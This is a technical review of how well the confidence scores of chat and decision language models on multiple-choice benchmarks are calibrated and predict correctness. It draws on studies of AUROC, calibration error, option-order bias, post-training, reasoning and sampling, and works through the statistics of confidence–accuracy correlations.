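*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a badly scaled score can still be useful. The models tested were all post-trained for chat and are now several generations old. The figures below come from the March 2025 preprint, which covers 15 models. A 15-model version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year.

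The researchers took up to 6,000 questions from each of five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two names fits a gap in a sentence. They put every question to the models in two phrasings, each asking for only the letter of the answer and a full stop. The confidence score was the probability of the answer letter at the point where the model wrote it, without rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to one. Because the models always wrote their most probable token, this was also the highest probability of any token in the vocabulary. For the 0.4% of replies with no recognisable answer, the researchers set confidence to zero and counted the replies as wrong.

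The table shows seven of the models, with results averaged over the ten combinations of benchmark and phrasing. The calibration error uses ten groups of equal size.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 0.713 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.727 | 0.125 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 | 0.221 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 | 0.298 |
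| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 | 0.167 |

Most of the 15 models were clearly overconfident, assigning probabilities above 0.95 to groups of answers of which only about 60% were right. Even so, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 132 of the 150 combinations of model, benchmark and phrasing, by a strict statistical test. More accurate models also tended to discriminate better. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with AUROC, but −0.07 with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues concluded that we should expect discrimination, but not calibration, to improve as chat models become more capable.

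An earlier version by Plaut and colleagues, dated October 2024, covered 14 models and reported similar results. AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC and −0.21 with calibration error.

Falcon 7B shows why supporters of this view distrust calibration error on its own. It had the lowest calibration error of the 15 models, but its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes. Confidence levels can also differ between models with little effect on how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B had little more than half the calibration error of Llama 3 8B, but their AUROCs differed by only 0.014.

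The evidence that calibration doesn't improve with accuracy is weaker than the evidence about AUROC. With only 15 models, the measured correlation of −0.07 between accuracy and calibration error is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.46. The result also depends heavily on Falcon 7B, which was usually wrong but not very confident. Without that model, the correlation is −0.39, which is still too uncertain to establish a link but gives little reason to think there is none.

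Discrimination also varied between benchmarks. Yi 34B had an AUROC of 0.718 on HellaSwag but 0.492 on WinoGrande, although its accuracy was fairly similar on the two (75.4% and 67.5%). Plaut and colleagues suggest that right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart on WinoGrande because its questions are designed to trick models.

### Abstaining with 20 labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues then tested whether the ranking was good enough to decide when a model should abstain. A model earned one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and lost one or two points for a wrong answer. For each model, they chose the confidence cut-off that scored best on 20 randomly selected questions and applied it to the rest.

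With a two-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions when it abstained on 46% of them. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 35.2 to 46.5. GPT-4o's rose less, from 59.9 to 61.4, because it made fewer mistakes and abstained on only 2% of questions. With a one-point penalty, GPT-4o gained just 0.3 points and Llama 3 70B gained nothing.

The largest gains are the least informative, because a model that always abstains scores 0 without needing a confidence score. Llama 2 7B, for example, went from −79.0 to −1.5 by abstaining on 98% of questions. A cut-off chosen from only twenty questions is also rather unreliable. Choosing it from half of all the questions gave GPT-4o a score of 66.1 instead of 61.4.

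If a model is calibrated, the cut-off can be calculated from the penalty without labelled questions. It is 0.67 when a wrong answer loses two points. If a model gives 0.95 to answers that are right 60% of the time, that cut-off would let through many answers that lose points on average, so the 20 labelled questions are needed to correct for the miscalibration.

### Results on newer models

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested 13 decision models on MedQA, a benchmark of 1,273 four-option questions from US medical exams (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, October 2026). Decision models are a new type of model that chooses among fixed options and returns a probability for each. Their AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the 13 models, calculated from the paper's figures,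 is 0.93, so the more accurate models tended to have higher AUROC, as with the older chat models.

The table shows what happens when a user accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.90.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 88.3% | 0.901 | 69% | 1.7% |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 0.865 | 82% | 7.4% |
| Clef | 84.8% | 0.865 | 65% | 3.4% |
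| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 59% | 12.8% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 16% | 3.0% |

Mercury Decide and Clef have the same AUROC and nearly the same accuracy, but Mercury Decide's error rate among accepted answers is more than twice Clef's. Much of this difference probably comes from the confidence scale, since Mercury Decide puts more of its answers above 0.90. A stricter cut-off for Mercury Decide alone should bring its error rate closer to Clef's. The same applies to Solar Decide Flash and Kev 4B. Kev 4B is the least accurate of the 13 models, but it makes few errors at this cut-off because its confidence rarely reaches it.

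The ranking can also get worse when the task changes. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested JEV on 172 Spanish exam questions about joint and immune diseases, in Spanish and in English translation. AUROC was 0.90 and 0.92, and only 1.5% of the answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were wrong. They then gave it descriptions of patients with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses each. On the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was on the list, AUROC fell to 0.74, and two of the 13 answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were wrong. These are small numbers, but rescaling the probabilities can't fix a fall in AUROC.

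*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compares eight measures of uncertainty on 12 models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best measures for separating right from wrong answers on 11 of the 12 models, but among the worst calibrated on several. An evaluator who chose a measure by calibration error alone could therefore reject the one that is best for detecting mistakes. However, the best AUROC was only 0.72, and no model got more than 47% of the questions right.

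Selective answering also helps less when a model is confident about nearly everything. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with an average confidence of at least 0.95 from two small models. Withholding the least confident 30% of these answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 78.8% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 81.4% for Qwen-8B.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They agree that good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But larger models tended to be better at both, which conflicts with the expectation that only discrimination will improve. The paper's token-based score averages over the whole response, including a short explanation, so it isn't directly comparable with the probability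 of an answer letter.

Two studies of other confidence scores show that a single AUROC can mislead. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) asked 33 models to state their confidence on MMLU questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) used only 108 questions per model, and GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC of 0.786 is based on only four wrong answers. AUROC is undefined for a model that makes no mistakes, so as models improve, evaluators need larger or harder benchmarks to measure it.

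### When the user sees the number

The main objection to judging confidence by discrimination alone is that a high AUROC is no reason to trust the confidence scores themselves. A doctor who sees "90%" next to a diagnosis will expect it to be right nine times out of ten, but AUROC would be the same if every score were divided by ten and the screen showed 9%. Fazla and colleagues write that calibration and discrimination are "not interchangeable" and that the choice of method depends on which one matters for the task.

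Developers can correct the scale before they show anyone a confidence score, and this works if the labelled questions used for the correction resemble the ones users will ask. The correction failed for LLaMA3 in the multilingual test by Zhou and colleagues because the model's errors differed between languages. JEV would have the same difficulty, since its probabilities matched its accuracy on exam questions but were 16 percentage points too high on average for the patient cases.

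The number of labelled questions also limits what the correction can guarantee. If 20 answers above a cut-off are all right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 answers without a mistake. Twenty questions may be enough to choose a useful cut-off, but not to show that accepted answers are almost always right. The reply is therefore convincing for a hospital that can label several hundred of its own cases, but much less so for someone asking a general-purpose chatbot an unfamiliar kind of question.

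### Right or wrong instead of soft accuracy

Supporters of the confidence–accuracy correlation also want confidence to be higher on the questions a model handles well. But they usually measure success by soft accuracy, while AUROC uses only whether the chosen answer is right.

Soft accuracy and correctness can rank questions differently. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to a wrong option and 0.48 to the correct one on one question, while on another it assigns 0.40 to the correct option and 0.20 to each of the others. Soft accuracy is higher on the first question, but the model gets that one wrong and the second one right. Someone who receives only the chosen answer still gets a wrong answer to the first question, however close the probabilities were.

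AUROC does have a simple relationship with one of the correlations in the earlier studies, the Spearman correlation between confidence and right/wrong correctness. If no two questions have the same confidence and a share p of the answers are right, then for a large set of questions

Spearman correlation = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

A correlation of 0.40 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73 if the model is right half the time, and 0.88 if it is right 90% of the time. No such formula exists for the correlation with soft accuracy, because two models with the same confidence scores and the same right and wrong answers can put different probabilities on the correct option when they are wrong.

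## Whether the probabilities of the option letters show the model's confidence

Entropy confidence, soft accuracy, calibration error and AUROC can all be computed from the same option probabilities. Critics of letter scoring argue that these probabilities may be unsuitable for all four measures, because a letter's probability can differ from the model's confidence in the answer it gives. They point to replies that contradict the first token, preferences for particular letters, the effects of post-training, and reasoning that determines the answer before the model writes the letter.

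### When the first token and the written answer disagree

A chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or with a refusal, even if the prompt asks for a single letter. The letter probabilities then describe a reply the model was not going to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave MMLU questions to six chat models and measured how often the most probable letter differed from the option chosen in the full reply. The table shows the results for five of them.

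| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods can give different answers even when their accuracy is similar. Mixtral's accuracies differ by 0.4 points, but its answers differed on 9% of the questions. On those questions, an evaluator who takes confidence from the letter probabilities and correctness from the reply is comparing confidence in one answer with the correctness of another.

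Refusals cause some of the disagreement between letter probabilities and written answers. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, although one option letter was still the most probable each time. The prompt can also distort the letter probabilities. When it included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter on about 85% of opinion questions, while its written answers varied much more.

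These models are several generations old, and newer evidence is more favourable. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the moral of a fable from five options. They took the first token each model wrote as its answer, and found that using the option probabilities of open models gave equivalent results. This suggests that the models followed the instruction to reply with a letter. The comparison cannot show whether a longer reply would have reached the same answer, because it used only the first token.

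### Letter preferences and option order

Letter probabilities also mix a model's judgement of an option with any preference for the letter beside it. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off and moved the options (heat, light, solar and electrical) through all four positions. The model chose A every time. When "heat" was at B or C, its probability was 0.44 and that of the wrong option at A was 0.56. When "heat" was at D, the probabilities were 0.32 and 0.68. Entropy confidence was therefore slightly higher with "heat" at D (0.55, compared with 0.51), although soft accuracy was lower.

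A bias towards one letter can make a model look confident even when it has no information about the answer. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.91 and the other letters 0.03 each, whatever the options say. Its entropy confidence is 0.71 for any single ordering of the options. If the evaluator shows the options in all four rotations and averages the probabilities for each answer text, every option gets 0.25 and entropy confidence falls to 0.

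Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. On those with at least four options, accuracy differed by 16.7 percentage points on average between the best and worst letter at which to place every correct answer. They also showed that a common measure of letter bias combines two things:

unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen answer changes when the options rotate. Positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the option letters, measured as a standard deviation. When the two are combined, a flip rate of 0.40 with a skew of 0.10 gives the same value as a flip rate of 0.10 with a skew of 0.40, so a low combined value does not show that a model's answers are stable.

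The usual remedies affect different parts of this product. Dividing the probabilities by an estimate of the model's letter preference mainly reduces the skew. Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order mainly reduces the flip rate. Used separately, they cut the 16.7-point difference to 9.6 and 8.2 points respectively, and used together they cut it to 5.3 points. However, when the multiplication made a model settle on one option, that option was wrong about two times in five.

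Option order matters less for the strongest recent models. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models for one-letter answers to MMLU questions. GPT-6.1-sol gave different answers on 1.7% of questions when asked twice with the same option order, and on 1.6% when the order changed. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6-luna, the only model for which order had a clear effect. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on a US law school admission test changed the results on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the strongest models, and on 25% to 30% for small ones. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost, which suggests random variation rather than a preference for certain positions.

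A model can still strongly prefer some letters when it lacks the information it needs. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the answer options for 400 legal questions but not the questions themselves. The model chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12% when the right answer was first and 65% when it was last. If the same happens on hard questions, letter preference will distort confidence most on the questions the model knows least about.

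### Sharper probabilities after post-training

Post-training can push letter probabilities towards 0 and 1 without a matching gain in accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six models on MMLU in three ways to separate the effect of this training from that of the chat format. The table gives the ECE of the letter probabilities.

| Model | Before post-training | After, plain prompt | After, chat format |
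|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training increased calibration error by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat format increased them by a further 0.027 and 1.1 points, respectively.

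The study describes calculating the Brier score over all four options, but its figures fit a calculation over the chosen option alone. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time in the chat format. At that accuracy, its Brier score over all four options could not exceed 0.32, but the study reports 0.42. This discrepancy affects comparisons with other papers more than comparisons within the table.

Sharpening also squeezes the confidence scores for different questions into a narrow range. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally, a top probability of 0.99 gives an entropy confidence of 0.95, and 0.999 gives 0.99. If the probabilities were calibrated, an error would be ten times as likely at a top probability of 0.99 as at 0.999.

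*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found similar sharpening in Gemma 4 31B, but for the first tokens of written solutions to maths problems rather than option letters. After post-training, the model put nearly all its probability on one first token, but forcing it to start with a less probable one barely changed its accuracy. Before post-training, its probabilities were more spread out, and accuracy fell from 70% with the most probable first token to 55% with the twentieth.

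### Reasoning before the letter

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of each letter depends on the reasoning as well as the question. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that the answer is B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, and the model then gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. An evaluator who looks at one reply will see 0.99, although the model's overall probability of answering B is about 0.70.

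Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models to answer MMLU questions either directly or after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE increased for five of the seven, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it went from 0.11 to 0.28. It fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy also improved. On the questions where a model gave the same answer both ways, reasoning increased ECE for all seven.

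*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that reasoning also makes the probabilities worse at ranking answers. The study tested models that answer questions about images, and measured how much of the possible reduction in errors an evaluator gets by withholding the least confident answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table compares the probability of the written answer with agreement, the share of ten sampled replies that give the most common answer. The model is Qwen3-VL-8B, and "trained to reason" refers to a separate version.

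| Benchmark | How the model answered | Accuracy | Answer probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (exam questions) | Directly | 38.1% | 0.450 | 0.107 |
| | Prompted to reason | 46.0% | 0.123 | 0.434 |
| | Trained to reason | 56.6% | 0.357 | 0.455 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | Directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| | Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| | Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |
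| Oxford-IIIT Pet (animal breeds) | Directly | 79.3% | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| | Prompted to reason | 76.2% | 0.231 | 0.264 |
| | Trained to reason | 77.2% | 0.120 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, the version trained to reason was the most accurate, but the probability of its answer was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 replies whose reasoning mentioned the final answer, all to general-knowledge questions about images. They hid every mention and recalculated the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the added confidence therefore came from the model having already written its answer.

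### Which commercial interfaces return token probabilities

Evaluators cannot get token probabilities for many reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (20 December 2023, now archived) explains how to request the log-probability of each output token and of up to five alternatives. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, as of May 2026, states that support for such settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

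In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer forum thread that OpenAI lists under 30 March 2026, a user quotes the error to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". However, another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from 18 January 2026, reports that those two models returned token probabilities when the user turned reasoning off, but not if the request also required a fixed output format.

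Google introduced the feature for Gemini on its Vertex AI service on 16 July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). It later stopped working for some newer models. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports an error with the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had returned the probabilities until that day. By August 2026, a user of Google's forum had the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

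Forum posts can go out of date quickly, and the OpenAI threads are about the GPT-5 series rather than GPT-6, so an evaluator should send a test request before planning a study around these probabilities.

### Counting repeated answers

Repeated sampling can estimate entropy confidence as well as soft accuracy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question several times in separate conversations, with the temperature above zero.
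2. Record which option each reply chooses, and decide in advance how to treat replies that choose none.
3. Divide the number of replies for each option by the total.
4. Use these shares in place of the option probabilities in the entropy formula.

If seven of ten replies choose B, two choose C and one chooses D, the normalised entropy is 0.58 and entropy confidence is 0.42. Soft accuracy is 0.70 if B is correct. Shuffling the options before each request and counting answers by their text makes a preference for a letter show up as disagreement between replies.

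Small samples give coarse results. With four options, five replies can produce only six values of entropy confidence, and ten can produce at most 23. Small samples also make models look too confident. If a model chooses at random among four options, its true entropy confidence is 0, but the estimate averages 0.27 with five replies and 0.12 with ten. If a model chooses one option 90% of the time, all ten replies will agree on 35% of such questions, giving an estimate of 1.

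The computation required grows with the number of replies. Ten samples per question on a benchmark of 10,000 questions require 100,000 replies, each with its own reasoning, while letter scoring needs one short calculation per question. Welch and colleagues note that running the samples in parallel saves time but not computation.

Agreement can also be misleading if a model makes the same mistake every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that reasoning makes this more likely, but its evidence on confidence is mixed. Versions without reasoning did better in all four main comparisons, but on only three of five individual datasets.

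The same paper calculates a limit that applies to letter probabilities as well as repeated answers. If a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses on the rest, no confidence score based on its output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. If such a model gets 70% right on a four-option benchmark, it must know 60% of the answers and guess a quarter of the others correctly. Even a score that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would then have an AUROC of only 0.93.

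Sampling may provide little information about very consistent models. GPT-6.1-sol gave different answers to the same request on only 1.7% of questions in the test by Ok and colleagues. Most of its sampled entropy scores would therefore be exactly 1, and a reader could not use them to choose which of the answers with that score to check.

### Asking the model for a percentage

An evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) prompts the model for its answer and a probability between 0 and 1, each in a labelled field that a program can read. This method works with any interface that returns text, and it adds only a few tokens to the reply. One number is enough for ECE or AUROC, but for normalised entropy and soft accuracy the evaluator needs a number for every option and must then rescale the four to sum to 1.

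When a model rates four options separately, its percentages can add up to far more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Qwen3 30B rated each option in turn in the chat format, and its ECE was 0.676. Only a quarter of the options were correct, so underconfidence could account for at most 0.25 of that error. The average rating must therefore have been at least 43%, which means the four ratings added up to at least 170% on average. If the model was overconfident at every level, they added up to about 370%.

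Rescaling such ratings to sum to 1 can change their meaning completely. Ratings of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% become 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. The entropy confidence is then 0.01, so a model that rated its top option at 90% appears almost completely undecided.

Stated confidence also depends on how the evaluator asks. In the same study, the percentages models gave were 18 points higher on average when an answer was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. The gap was 27 points when models rated their confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

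Models asked to state their confidence don't always give a usable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that with one phrasing of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in fewer than 1% of replies on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, while other phrasings often worked. On MMLU-Pro, five small models greatly overstated their accuracy, and their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the average probability of their chosen letter.

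### Letter probabilities when the model answers directly

Defenders of letter probabilities can reply that most of these problems are smaller when the model answers with a letter straight away. In that case, repeated sampling only gives a noisy estimate of the letter probabilities.

The results from Welch and colleagues support this reply. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, the probability of its answer ranked right answers above wrong ones better than agreement did on all three benchmarks in the table, with about a tenth as many responses. Letter probabilities can also help identify questions where option order matters. In the test of 41 models by Ok and colleagues, normalised entropy from a single option order distinguished questions whose answers would change when the options were rotated from those whose answers would stay the same, with a median AUROC of 0.85.

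In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether letter scores reflect more than the difficulty of a question. Qwen 2.5 7B made simple two-option judgements about images, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. Among equally difficult images that varied in irrelevant details, the model was more often right when the gap between its two answer scores was larger. After the researchers fitted a single temperature for each task, the resulting confidence was well calibrated on 2,000 new images per task.

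In more complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness even after accounting for difficulty, but the detailed pattern expected from the researchers' theory disappeared. Exam questions are also less controlled than these images. On ordinary benchmarks, Plaut and colleagues found that chat models' letter probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

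This reply applies only to direct answers. On MathVista, for example, the probabilities of Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers cannot show which of the reasoning-trained version's answers to trust, although that version is more accurate.

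## What a high correlation does and does not show

If a model answers immediately with a letter, its option probabilities may be a fair record of its confidence. Even then, the correlation between entropy confidence and soft accuracy does not measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated model can show no correlation, and the correlation can be high even when a model's confidence is useless for finding its mistakes.

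### Calibrated models with low correlations

A model that gives the four options 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 on every question and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, because its top probability matches its accuracy. But its correlation is undefined. Its entropy confidence is 0.32 on every question, and without variation in confidence, the numerator and denominator of the correlation formula are both 0.

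If the top probability varies only slightly between questions, the correlation is defined but small. Suppose another model's top probability is 0.72 on half the questions and 0.68 on the other half, and the model is right at exactly those rates. For a calibrated model, the correlation between top probability and correctness is the standard deviation of the top probability divided by that of correctness, which here is 0.02 / 0.46 = 0.04. For a second calibrated model with top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, the correlation is 0.25 / 0.46 = 0.55. Both models are perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time. The correlations differ only because the second model's chance of being right varies more from question to question.

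A user would still prefer the second model, because its confidence helps identify the answers worth checking. But that is an advantage in discrimination, and an evaluator would be wrong to take 0.04 as a sign of poor calibration.

### High correlations from uninformative confidence

A misleadingly high correlation matters more than a misleadingly low one to evaluators who treat a high value as a good sign. Entropy confidence and soft accuracy come from the same option probabilities, so they can rise together even if confidence is unrelated to which answers are right.

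Let p be the top probability, and suppose the other three options share the rest equally. Suppose also that the top option is correct with the same probability, a, whatever the value of p. Soft accuracy is p when the top option is correct and (1 − p)/3 when it isn't, so its expected value is

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)/3 = (1 − a)/3 + p(4a − 1)/3

Expected soft accuracy rises with the top probability p whenever accuracy a exceeds 1/4, the rate expected from random guessing among four options. Raising p increases soft accuracy on questions the model gets right and reduces it on those it gets wrong, and above 25% accuracy the gains outweigh the losses.

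In the table, a model answers ten questions. Its top probability is 0.90 on five of them and 0.40 on the other five, and it gets four right in each group.

| Top probability | Top option | Questions | Entropy confidence | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Correct | 4 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | Correct | 4 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

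Average soft accuracy is 0.73 in the first group and 0.36 in the second. The correlation between entropy confidence and soft accuracy is 0.59, which would be the third highest in the Persian study. But the model is right 80% of the time in both groups, so the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a random ranking. The model is also poorly calibrated. Its top probability differs from its accuracy by 0.10 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, which gives an ECE of 0.25.

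The built-in correlation also grows with accuracy, and there is a limit to how large it can get. Let u = (4p − 1)/3, which is 0 for an even spread and 1 for certainty. Soft accuracy is then 1/4 + uz/4, where z is 3 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average of z is 4a − 1 and the average of z² is 8a + 1. Because z is unrelated to u, the correlation between u and soft accuracy cannot exceed

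(4a − 1) / √(8a + 1)

The correlation gets close to this limit when the model spreads its probability almost evenly across the answers on most questions and puts nearly all of it on one answer on a few. The limit also applies to entropy confidence, because expected soft accuracy is linear in p, so no other score that depends only on p can have a stronger correlation with soft accuracy than p itself.

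In the next table, the two confidence levels stay at 0.90 and 0.40, and only the accuracy changes from row to row. Within each row, accuracy is the same at both levels, so AUROC is 0.5.

| Accuracy | Correlation with soft accuracy | Limit for any confidence levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.95 |

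If a model answers every question correctly, its soft accuracy equals its top probability, so the correlation between them is exactly 1, even though there are no mistakes to detect. The correlation should therefore rise from an older model to a more accurate successor, even if the newer model's confidence is no better a guide to which of its answers are wrong.

Real models rarely divide the remaining probability evenly, and this changes the accuracy above which expected soft accuracy rises with the top option's probability, p. If the correct option gets all the remaining probability whenever the top option is wrong, accuracy must be above 50%. If the correct option gets none of it in those cases, any accuracy above zero is enough.

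With that caveat, the limit helps to interpret published correlations. In the Persian study, Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.75 at 46% accuracy, where the limit is 0.39. If the reported sign is right, its confidence probably helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-14B's correlation of 0.41, at 49.2% accuracy, is below its limit of 0.44, so it could have arisen even if the model's confidence did not help to separate them.

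### Models that reliably choose a wrong answer

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, used the same two measures, calling soft accuracy "accuracy" and entropy confidence "output consistency". They trained ten open models to predict their own soft accuracy on a question before answering it, then tested the predictions on topics left out of training.

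On a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with soft accuracy, but they were far too high on many questions where soft accuracy was close to 0. On each of these questions, the model put nearly all its probability on one wrong option. The predictions more closely followed entropy confidence, with a correlation of 0.94, and entropy confidence is high whether the favoured option is right or wrong. The plot of predictions against soft accuracy was U-shaped, with high predictions at both ends.

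Two quantities that correlate this strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. Given the correlations of 0.81 and 0.94, the correlation between entropy confidence and soft accuracy in this test must be at least 0.54, allowing for rounding. It was therefore fairly high despite the many confident mistakes.

Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains errors, so a model can be as consistent about a falsehood as about a fact. They suggest that such mistakes may be impossible to detect from inside the model. On arithmetic questions that resembled the training questions, the predictions did correlate more strongly with soft accuracy (0.99) than with entropy confidence (0.84). This closer match with soft accuracy seems to come from training on similar questions, because the predictions of models trained on arithmetic went back to following entropy confidence when tested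 on science and medicine.

### Murphy's identity

Meteorologists worked out decades ago what a correlation leaves out. Murphy (1988) compared a forecaster's mean squared error with that of a simple reference forecast, such as always stating the long-run average, and split the resulting skill score into three terms. climpred, a software package for checking climate forecasts, documents the formula. For a language model it becomes

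skill = r² − (r − s_p/s_o)² − ((p̄ − a)/s_o)²

Here r is the correlation between top probability and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), s_p and s_o are the standard deviations of top probability and correctness, p̄ is the mean top probability, and a is accuracy. Skill is 1 − B/[a(1 − a)], where B is the Brier score and a(1 − a) is the baseline Brier score from using the overall accuracy as the confidence on every question. A skill of 1 is perfect, and a negative skill is worse than the baseline.

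The proof starts from the Brier score, which equals (p̄ − a)² + s_p² + s_o² − 2r × s_p × s_o. Dividing the score by s_o², which is a(1 − a), and subtracting the result from 1 gives the three terms.

Skill is therefore the squared correlation minus two penalties. The penalty for the wrong scale is zero only when s_p/s_o equals r, as it does for a calibrated model, and the penalty for the wrong average is zero only when mean confidence equals accuracy. The table applies the identity to the earlier ten-answer example, in which the model gets all five answers right in the first group and two of five in the second.

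| Stated probabilities | Squared correlation | Penalty for scale | Penalty for average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.40 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.76 | −0.38 |

The correlation is 0.65 in all three rows. In the last row, a user would do better to ignore the stated probabilities and assume every answer has a 70% chance of being right.

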